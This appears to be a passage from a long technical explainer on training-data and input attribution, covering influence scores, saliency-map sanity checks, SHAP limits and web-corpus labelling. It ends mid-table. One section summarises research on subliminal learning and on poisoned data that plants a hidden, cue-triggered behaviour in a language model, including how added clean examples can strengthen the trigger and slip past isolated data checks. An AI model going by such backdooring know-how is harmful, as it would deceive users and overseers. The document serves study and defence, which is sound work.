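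Some indirect evidence is obviously related to the pattern a model learns from it. The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has a plural subject and a matching "themselves", but no relative clause between them. For the 11 patterns where the comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the structural conditions for direct evidence a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. A few sentences classed as indirect may be direct evidence that the rules missed. For instance, the rule for "this" and "those" covered only nouns on a fixed list, so a sentence with "those products" counted as indirect.

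Direct evidence was more common at the top of the rankings. For sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", direct evidence made up 90 percent of the 100 most influential sentences but only 15 percent of the top 60,000. For "themselves" after a relative clause, it made up only 1.4 percent of the top 100. An investigator who reads a few dozen highly ranked passages may therefore see mostly direct evidence for one ability and almost none for another.

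Five patterns had enough direct evidence for another comparison. Removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern reduced accuracy less than removing the influential sentences that didn't contain it. This doesn't mean that direct evidence is less useful, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct sentences at random but the indirect ones by influence. Between 13 and 87 percent of the direct evidence also stayed in the corpus, depending on the pattern. The model could have learned the pattern from the remaining examples, just as the other copies of (3, 6) kept the slope almost unchanged.

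These checks involved retraining 270 models, each of which typically took about a day on one high-end graphics processor.

### Removing a property and searching for its source

Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, removed every sentence they could find that contained it from the first model's training data, and trained a second model on the rest. They then looked for test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. They had good reason to think the removed sentences mattered for these questions, so they could check whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly.

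The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts about the world, such as which city is the capital of Poland. The largest models had about 356 million parameters and trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To separate the pattern from everything else in a test sentence, the researchers ranked each training example z by the difference between its influence on the right answer, s⁺, and on a wrong one, s⁻:

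ΔI(z) = I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

The table shows results for the largest models. The last column gives the share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that contained the property, using the best of three influence methods.

| Property | Accuracy with the property in the data | Accuracy without it | Questions tested | Top ten containing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 86% |
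| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative or similar context | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

Many of the most influential sentences lacked the property, even when the answer probably depended on sentences that had it. Some were errors, but others were plausibly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself" because both link a later word to the subject. For models trained on more text, the most influential sentences included fewer reflexives and more of these related constructions. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that influential passages are more abstract for larger models.

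The first row shows why a retraining check is needed before judging an influence method. Removing the sentences with "there" lowered accuracy by only 6.8 points, so the model mostly kept the ability. In a hand-checked sample, the filter found only 78 percent of the relevant sentences, largely because damaged text caused errors in the automatic grammar analysis. Some of the remaining ability may therefore come from direct evidence that the filter missed.

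Facts were even harder to remove. The Wikipedia model answered correctly for 659 of the 3,221 facts in the test. For each of these, the researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and for less common names they also deleted sentences that mentioned only one. The retrained model still answered correctly for 398 of the 659. It may have learned some of these from indirect evidence, such as the kinds of text in which a name appears. The test was multiple choice, so a tendency to pick common names could also have helped, and the search for names may have missed some spellings.

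The second Wikipedia model, trained without the deleted sentences, lost 261 facts that the full model had got right but gained 158 that the full model had got wrong, for a net loss of 3.2 points. Sindlinger and colleagues think the gains came partly from deletions that removed text about competing answers. In their view, for example, a model that has seen little about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic, which leaves Prague as the best choice.

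The researchers examined the ten most influential sentences for individual facts in the Wikipedia model, using a version of EK-FAC without its final correction. Of these sentences, 66 percent mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of the rest showed only the form of the relation, like the Gerlaw City passage that TrackStar ranked highly for Disneyland. About 22 percent of the sentences were less meaningful fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because the method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight.

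A real investigation would be harder than this one in two ways. The researchers searched a sample of 5 million sentences plus all the relevant sentences for each fact, which made the relevant sentences more common than in the full corpus. They also compared the right answer with a wrong one that differed only in the property of interest. Without that comparison, influence scores were much worse at finding reflexives and words such as "anymore". Someone who asks why a chatbot gave a piece of advice has no ready-made wrong answer of this kind to compare it with.

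Keyword search ranked sentences with reflexives perfectly because the researchers had defined this property by a list of words. Influence methods did better than keyword search on most of the other properties. They are therefore most useful when an investigator does not know which words to search for, but this is also when it is hardest to tell whether a surprising result is real.

### Procedures behind reasoning

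A language model can solve an arithmetic problem that appears nowhere in its training data, so the answer may come from a method in that data instead of a statement of the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such methods in the training data of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions involved tasks such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line and solving a linear equation.

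For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent of the time for the larger one. These rates may understate how often the models relied on stated facts, because the passages were only a sample of the pretraining data and the researchers deliberately included questions that the models got wrong. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The answers to intermediate steps were usually missing too.

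The influential passages for reasoning often showed how to do a similar calculation. For most questions about slopes, the top 100 included several passages that gave the procedure as a formula or as computer code. Such a passage might teach the calculation

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

without containing any of the numbers in the question. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, because they all needed the same procedure. The researchers found this kind of correlation in three of the four combinations of task and model they tested, but not among factual questions, which mostly depended on separate sets of passages.

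Individual passages also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the response. So no single passage satisfactorily explains how the model solved the problem. A better explanation would describe a group of passages, such as "worked slope calculations in code", and how that group affected the model's ability. This fits the *MathaMAGICal* experiments on small models, where the effects of whole families of arithmetic text were more stable than the scores of individual blocks.

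Ruis and colleagues tested their influence scores in a smaller experiment by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing the examples with the highest scores reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. This supports the use of the scores, but the researchers did not repeat pretraining without the influential passages, so the link between those passages and reasoning remains an estimate.

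*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models first on abstract data from simple algorithms, with none of the meaning of ordinary text, and then on standard datasets of language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the results of the second. An investigator who searched the abstract data for the content of a later answer would find nothing, because the model had learned a way of handling information from it.

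### A few words in a long document

The methods so far score a whole sentence or passage. In a long document, though, only a few words may matter, and a single score combines their effect with that of the surrounding text.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, encountered this problem when they tried to find the training text that made a model toxic. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text and collected prompts with toxic completions. They averaged the gradients of these completions into one query for toxicity in general and used EK-FAC to rank the training documents by their influence on it. Then they deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Deleting up to 10 percent of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half reduced it by 33 percent, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting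 ordinary text.

The researchers then scored individual tokens. A document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its gradient, and therefore its influence, can be divided among them. They also subtracted the influence on harmless completions, because common words and punctuation had high scores for both kinds of text. For token j of document i, the score is

Sᵢⱼ = (g(toxic) − g(harmless))ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(xᵢⱼ)

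where each g is an average gradient for one kind of completion. They selected tokens from the top 1 percent of scores, favouring documents in which these were concentrated, and included the tokens immediately beside them. The selection was limited to 2 percent of all tokens. Instead of deleting these tokens, they changed the training loss so that the model was penalised for giving them a high probability.

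The table compares this method with two ordinary filters that remove whole documents. Lower perplexity means better prediction of ordinary text.

| Training data for the 160-million-parameter model | Prompts with at least one toxic completion in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56.0% | 25.8 |
| Documents with banned words removed | 39.0% | 25.6 |
| Documents flagged by a toxicity classifier removed | 30.4% | 25.6 |
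| Influential tokens penalised | 5.4% | 26.8 |

The token method worked far better, although it did more damage to general ability in larger models. In a model with about a billion parameters, perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0. Coalson and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier to choose their queries and to grade the results, which may have helped their method. But it also did better on a different classifier for implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes expressed without offensive words. In another model of about that size, the share of prompts with an implicitly toxic completion fell from 56 to 23 percent with the token method and to 41 percent with filtering of whole documents.

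*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* suggests that document deletion failed because researchers scored a different unit of text from the one that mattered. That is plausible, but the experiment changed the size of the unit, the scoring method and the treatment of the selected text all at once. Redundancy is another possible explanation. Coalson and colleagues argue that deleting toxic text is not enough because a model can still learn from what is left, whereas a penalty discourages the behaviour. Isolating the effect of the unit would require penalising whole documents, or deleting individual tokens, and comparing the results.

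Tokens selected using one model's scores also worked for training other models, including models of different sizes. Toxicity stayed about as low as when each model used its own selection. All the models trained on the same text, so this does not show that the method would work on another corpus. But it suggests that a large selection of tokens can be reliable even if the exact rank of any one token is not.

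Investigators of web text can therefore examine individual tokens as well as sequences, documents or sets of copies. Tokens give the finest detail, but a single token means little without its context, so Coalson and colleagues included the neighbouring tokens.

### Effects that a reader cannot see

A reader can at least see how an offensive phrase or a formula for a slope might have affected a model. Some training data affect a model without giving the reader any such clue.

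In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the experiments. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats much more often than before, although no animal appeared in its fine-tuning data.

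One possible explanation is that the preference slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, and that adjusting the student's parameters to imitate those choices also changes the student's preference. Other researchers traced the effect to the points in the lists where the two models would have predicted different numbers, and found that it disappears if the student does not train on those points. The numbers therefore carry information about the teacher in a form that a person would not recognise.

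Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile. They fine-tuned open models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also tended to fade when the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in its fine-tuning data. This makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for most of what a chatbot does. This is less certain for closed models, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

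Retraining can reveal such an effect even though reading the data cannot. If a student prefers cats after training on the teacher's numbers but not after training on an ordinary model's numbers, the teacher's numbers must have caused the preference. This comparison requires someone to suspect the numbers, and nothing in their appearance gives a reason to.

The effect of an example can also depend on what else is in the training set. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned data, which are examples chosen to give a model a hidden behaviour. In the experiments, some poisoned examples had little effect alone but produced a hidden behaviour after the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, which one would expect to dilute the poison. The behaviour then appeared mainly when the user's request or the model's instructions contained a particular cue.

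Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on linear regression. Suppose a model estimates how strongly a behaviour is associated with a task and with a cue:

behaviour = a · task + b · cue

In the poisoned data, the task and the cue always occur together with the behaviour. The data determine only the sum of the task's coefficient, a, and the cue's coefficient, b. Training may assign most of that sum to the task, so the behaviour does not appear in other tasks. Clean examples contain the task without the cue or the behaviour, so they push a towards zero. This leaves b to account for the behaviour in the poisoned examples, and the model learns to associate the behaviour with the cue. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation, since a language model is far more complicated than a regression with two terms.

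Here the other examples make the poisoned ones matter more, whereas with the ten copies of (3, 6), the other examples made each copy matter less. In both cases, an influence score calculated for one training set may be wrong for another. Clarke and colleagues conclude that safety checks that examine or filter data in isolation may miss examples that become harmful in combination.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect even with labelled data, when they trained all the parameters of a small classifier of handwritten digits. Some of the training images had wrong labels and a visible mark. When the researchers added correctly labelled images without the mark, the classifier became about six times as likely to misread new digits with the mark.

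## Explaining a prediction from its input: named columns, pixels and words

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know what on the application counted against them, rather than which past borrowers shaped the model. Input attribution addresses this question by scoring the parts of a single input, which vary with the kind of data. A loan table has named columns, a photograph has only pixels, and a prompt has words whose meaning depends on the words around them.

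### Dividing a loan score between two columns

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a simple formula:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments

An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed three payments scores −10. The average applicant earns 50,000, has missed one payment and scores 15. Changing the average applicant's values to this applicant's, one column at a time, divides the gap of −25 between the two columns. Lowering the income to 40,000 takes the score from 15 to 10, and raising the missed payments to three takes it from 10 to −10. Income therefore contributes −5 and missed payments −20.

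Changing the columns in the opposite order gives the same result because the formula adds their effects. The order would matter if a missed payment counted double for people on low incomes. To handle such cases, the Shapley value averages each column's effect over every possible order. Ghorbani and Zou used this rule from game theory to share credit among training examples, based on the performance of models trained on some of them. Applied to columns, it uses the average score when some columns have this applicant's values and the rest have values taken from other applicants.

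For a linear formula, a column's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. This gives 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5 for income and −10 × (3 − 1) = −20 for missed payments. SHAP, one of the most widely used explanation methods, estimates Shapley values for more complicated models.

The larger contribution comes from a column named "missed payments", so the applicant can check whether the bank counted them correctly. If the columns were called A and B, the arithmetic would be the same, but the applicant could do nothing with the result. The applicant can't tell from these numbers why the model takes off ten points for each missed payment, because that depends on the loans it learned from.

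### Pixels without names

A typical image classifier takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for that many inputs, since even 20 table columns have more than a million possible subsets. Faster computers would not make the results readable, because a person can't interpret a contribution of −0.002 from the red value of the pixel in row 112, column 87.

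Researchers therefore display the scores as a picture, called a saliency map, in which brighter areas mark the pixels that mattered more. The simplest kind uses the gradient of the class score S:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, whereas this one is with respect to the pixels. It gives the rate at which the score for "husky" would change if each colour value changed slightly. Other methods modify this idea:

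- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, which makes cleaner pictures.
- Grad-CAM uses the coarse grid of the network's last convolutional layer, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels.

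A saliency map shows where in an image the model responded, but it doesn't name the feature there as a column name does in a table. A person who sees a bright patch over a husky's ears has to supply the name, and will probably conclude that the model recognised the ears, although it may have responded to the texture of the fur or to the sky behind it.

*Why Does It Look There?* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tried to fill this gap by following a classifier of handwritten digits through training. The researchers sorted the image patches into 32 recurring patterns and recorded which ones gained importance as the model became more confident. The model learned early to separate 7s from 2s and 6s, using pieces of stroke that those digits usually lack, but took longer to separate them from 1s and 9s. This is more informative than a single map, but the patterns are numbered rather than named, and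 the evidence that they drove the model's confidence is correlational. The researchers tested the method only on digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Scrambling the model

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that some popular maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that outlines objects in a picture without a trained model. They proposed two tests.

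In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same no matter how many layers they randomized.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. When they were applied to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped correlating with the original pattern almost as soon as randomisation began. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's shape shows even when the gradients are noise, and a viewer could easily mistake the result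 for a sensible explanation.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in a dataset of handwritten digits and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. The network had learned nothing about what a 0 looks like, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. A map that does this cannot show what a model learned from the relationship between images and labels.

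*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that methods that don't modify the gradients do respond to random weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures had contributed to failures in the original tests. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks with two objects in each image, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave clearly different maps for untrained ones.

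Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, added two objections to the randomisation tests. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles the previous map. Scrambling the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave it unmarked both before and after the scrambling. When the researchers covered parts of images and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients. They concluded that the randomisation tests should not be used to rank methods.

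The tests remain in use as a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Methods are hard to test because nobody has a correct map to compare their results with. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that people can mark where an object is, but the evidence a model relies on is internal and may lie elsewhere. If a model detects pneumonia by recognising the hospital, a faithful map would highlight something other than the lungs.

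Covering parts of the image tests a map without needing a correct one for comparison, but the result depends on what replaces the covered parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps for a model that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed the highest-scoring patches first and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. The table shows four of the methods and a random ranking. Lower numbers mean that confidence fell faster, so the map is more faithful.

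| Method | Patches replaced with black | Patches replaced with white | Patches hidden inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

When the patches are blacked out, all four methods look about as good as chance, probably because the model had never seen scans with black squares. Preventing the model from using the patches at all shows the differences between the methods much more clearly. Most methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, including some that did poorly on this measure, so a map that looks right to a doctor may still misrepresent the model. The classifier was right only 57 percent of the time, and the ranking might differ for a more accurate one.

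This problem is milder for a loan table than for a breast scan, which has no average patch to substitute. Replacing an applicant's income with the average income gives a record that could belong to a real person, if the other columns are consistent with that income.

### Words and generated text

A reader knows what a word means, unlike a pixel, but that meaning may change from one text to the next, while a column keeps its meaning from row to row. Suppose a model scores a film review at −1 if it contains only "bad", 0 if it contains only "not", and +0.5 if it contains "not bad". The Shapley value averages each word's effect on the score over the two orders in which the words can be added, which gives "not" +0.75 and "bad" −0.25. These values correctly add up to 0.5, but "bad" counts against a film that the reviewer was praising. Scoring the phrase as one unit would avoid this.

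Someone must then decide what the units are. *CafGa* (2025) describes a tool that lets people choose how to group the words. Experts preferred the human-made groupings to two automatic ones in 64 percent of comparisons, but there were only four experts.

Attribution methods give different results even for a classifier with two possible answers. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows several of them highlighting different words in the same negative film review. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that a preference for certain words or positions can come from the attribution method, the type of model or even the random seed. A high score for "the" may mean that the model relies on that word or that the method is wrong, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

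A chatbot's answer is harder to explain because it is a sequence of predictions, one for each token. Suppose a chatbot tells a gardener to "water them deeply twice a week". When the model predicts "twice", its input includes the gardener's question and the words it has just produced, "water them deeply". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that these generated words deserve a high score if the aim is to explain the next token, but are part of what needs explaining if the aim is to explain the whole answer. The same method therefore gives different scores for the same answer, depending on the aim.

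The number of possible answers is also enormous, because it grows exponentially with length (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens. Many of them mean the same thing, such as "targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "we suggest targeted radiation therapy", so a change in wording doesn't always change the meaning. And because a chatbot usually picks tokens partly at random, two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance.

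Rauba and colleagues therefore compare groups of answers. They replace one word of the prompt with a similar word, generate many answers to both versions, and measure whether the two sets differ in meaning by more than answers to the original prompt differ among themselves. In one example, a request for legal advice, the answers were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. Anyone with access to the chatbot could obtain this useful finding, but it shows only that the answers changed, not how.

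Recent tests of word-level scores in language models are not encouraging. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared eight scoring methods on a Llama model and a Mistral model, using three classification tasks and two open-ended writing tasks. They first found a flaw in an existing measure, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and checks how well the model's prediction is preserved. The measure favors methods with higher average scores because they keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average and beat most of the real methods, several of which kept about 20.

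Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share of the input. When they kept only the high-scoring words, no method was clearly best, and most beat random scores only if the test kept more than half of the input. When they removed the high-scoring words instead, their own method had the best average on both models, but two or three of the eight methods, depending on the model, did worse on average than random scores. A user who wants to know which three words mattered would therefore get little reliable help. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order or the models need most of the text to do the task.

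A language model's attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Averaging these weights is a quick but unreliable way to score each word's influence on the output. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead learned how much to rely on each set of weights by removing tokens and measuring how the output changed. Their scores matched those from methods that remove tokens many times for each answer, but took far less computation. Using the scores to cut unimportant text from a model's input also improved its answers.

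Grammar is one of the few areas where the right explanation for a prediction is known in advance. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) tests attribution methods on sentences like this, annotated with the word that should matter. The annotation provides some of what a labelled dataset would, but nobody could annotate a request for gardening advice in the same way.

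### Using a simple model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she writes that when data are structured and have meaningful features, complex models such as neural networks often perform no better than simple ones such as logistic regression or short lists of rules.

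Rudin gives the example of a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used. Anyone can apply the rules by hand and see exactly why they gave a result.

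Rudin also objects to explaining a complex model with a simpler approximation. An approximation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Any other approximation will sometimes describe the model incorrectly, and a person reading a single explanation cannot tell whether it is correct.

One reply is that this is often true but not always. A lender with millions of customers may value even a small gain in accuracy, and it has to try both kinds of model to find out whether there is one. Zachary Lipton had argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a linear model may need heavily engineered inputs to compete with a neural network, and that these inputs are themselves hard to understand. A weight on "income" is easy to interpret, but a weight on "six-month change in the ratio of card debt to credit limit, standardised by region" is much less so, even though the column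 has a name.

Rudin's claim is also limited to data with meaningful features. For photographs, neural networks are far more accurate than rules about individual pixels, and Rudin's own work on images builds understandable parts into a network. The argument therefore suggests that predictions from tables are easier to explain not only because named columns make explanations easier to read, but also because they make it possible to use a simpler model.

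### When named columns mislead

Names do not guarantee a correct explanation. Suppose the bank adds a column for monthly pay, which is always one-twelfth of annual income. These two expressions give every applicant the same number:

0.5 × income

0.25 × income + 3 × monthly pay

With the first, income contributes −5 for the applicant who earns 10,000 less than average. With the second, income contributes −2.5 and monthly pay another −2.5. Two banks could make identical decisions about every customer but give different reasons for them.

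Some versions of SHAP fill in the missing columns with values that fit the known ones, so they never combine a high income with low monthly pay. But earlier researchers found that this approach can give large scores to columns the model never uses. For example, monthly pay would receive −2.5 even if the bank used the first expression, which leaves it out, because monthly pay reveals the income.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features one at a time fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring groups can succeed. Every kind of data can have correlated features, but a bank can probably spot that two columns both measure pay. In a photograph, almost every pixel is correlated with its neighbours, and the image doesn't come with a list of groups.

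*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general result, which applies to tables as well as images. It covers methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, like the −5 and −20 that add up to −25. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would have had alone.

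A model whose only column is income shows the cause of the problem. Completeness requires income's score to equal the applicant's result minus the average result. Suppose that difference is −5 in two models. In the first, the result rises steadily with income. In the second, it falls slightly as income goes from 35,000 to 45,000, then climbs steeply. Income's score is −5 in both, but a small pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second.

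Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always construct such pairs if the models are flexible enough, as neural networks are. They treat the user as running a test, for instance of whether a higher income would raise the score. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, both for the least favourable model. For any test based only on a complete and linear attribution,

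sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves the same total. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour these methods recover exactly, so the explanation of the original loan formula still holds.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so they also ran experiments on three collections of small images and five tables, including ones on credit approvals and the origins of wines. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset. For individual features, they asked whether raising the value would increase the model's output more than lowering it, and whether changing the value had an unusually large effect. They found the true answers by changing the feature and running the model again.

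SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment, on both tables and images. Simpler methods sometimes did much better on tables. These included plain gradients and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

This is the most direct evidence that inputs with named columns are easier to explain, but a program did all the scoring, so the names did not affect the result. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were closer to linear. The image networks also had a different design, and each of their "features" was a single pixel, which people rarely ask about. The experiment therefore supports Rudin's point about simple models more than any effect of the schema.

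They recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They calculate that about 20,000 runs could test ten pixels of a watermark with perfect specificity and over 90 percent sensitivity, provided the model's output never changes too abruptly. Named columns make it easy to ask a definite question. An applicant can ask what would happen with one missed payment instead of three, and the bank can enter the new number. But someone testing whether a classifier depends on a husky's ears must first find the ears and decide what to put in their place.

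### What people learn from explanations

A readable explanation should help people predict what a model will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with a table of census records and a set of film reviews. Participants guessed a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations of other predictions. LIME explanations clearly improved their guesses for the table, but there was no clear evidence that they helped with the reviews. This is consistent with named columns making explanations more useful. But the study used only one dataset of each kind, so the difference could also come from the length of the reviews or the particular models. It did not include photographs.

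*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes a study of people who saw highlighted words that a model associated with fake reviews. The words were correct clues with clear meanings, but participants couldn't tell why a word like "Chicago" should matter, so they ignored the highlights or invented reasons that had nothing to do with the model. When they also saw descriptions of broader language patterns, suggested by another AI model, they began to reason about those patterns instead of single words.

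A language model can also explain its predictions in sentences instead of scoring words. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that these explanations help other models predict the model's behaviour. About 7 percent of explanations from the strongest models tested were highly misleading, compared with about 15 percent from two small models. People may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

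## Adding labels and traceable sources to unstructured data

The applicant who was refused a loan can understand the explanation partly because the bank's table has named columns. Researchers have tried to add similar structure to web text and the models trained on it. Some label the corpus, some name parts of a trained model, and others change how the model is trained so that sources stay traceable. A name can make an explanation easier to read without making it true, so the main question about each attempt is whether the added structure reveals what caused an output.

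*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* distinguishes five claims that people make about training data, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: these data influenced the behaviour | Influence estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
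| Explanation: this property of the data is the reason | Reading the data and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| Prediction: the relationship holds in new cases | Correct forecasts for cases that played no part in finding it | Whether changing the data would have the expected effect |
| Intervention: changing the data changes the behaviour | A comparison that isolates the change and checks for side effects | Whether the reason behind the change was right, and whether the result carries over |
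| Mechanism: this is how the data shaped the model's internal workings | A separately tested account linking data, internal activity and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

Suppose a developer deletes all forum threads from a corpus and the retrained model becomes more polite. The deletion caused the change, but the reason could be that the forums contained insults, or that formal writing now makes up more of the corpus.

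### Labels for web pages

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, point out that ImageNet's makers collected photographs to fit a hierarchy of concepts, while a web corpus contains whatever passed its filters. Their tool, WebOrganizer, adds categories afterwards by giving every page one of 24 topics, such as "Home & Hobbies", and one of 24 formats, such as "Tutorial" or "Q&A Forum". The thread about watering tomatoes would probably fall under Home & Hobbies and Q&A Forum.

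Grouping pages by website would have been simpler, but it would have produced far too many groups. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, 14.7 million sites contributed no more than 1,000 pages each. The team studied existing web directories, drafted broad categories, and had a language model with 405 billion parameters sort sample pages into them. When the model could not reliably tell two categories apart, as with comment sections and discussion forums, the team merged them. The categories therefore partly reflect what a language model can distinguish. Running such a large model on a whole corpus would have taken an enormous amount of computation, so the team trained classifiers with 140 million parameters to imitate it.

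To check that topic and format provide separate information, they calculated the normalised mutual information:

NMI = 2 · I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

H measures how varied each set of labels is, and I measures how much knowing a page's topic T tells you about its format F. The result was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means the labels are unrelated and 1 means each determines the other. The team also had a standard clustering program sort the pages into 24 groups without giving it any categories. These groups overlapped much more with the topics (0.46) than with the formats (0.13), and the program did not name them.

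Wettig and colleagues then tested whether the groups affect a model's performance. For each way of grouping the text, they trained 512 very small models on different proportions of the groups and used the results to predict the best mixture for two benchmarks. They then trained larger models with a billion parameters on 29 billion tokens chosen according to these mixtures.

| How the team chose the text | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks |
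|---|---|
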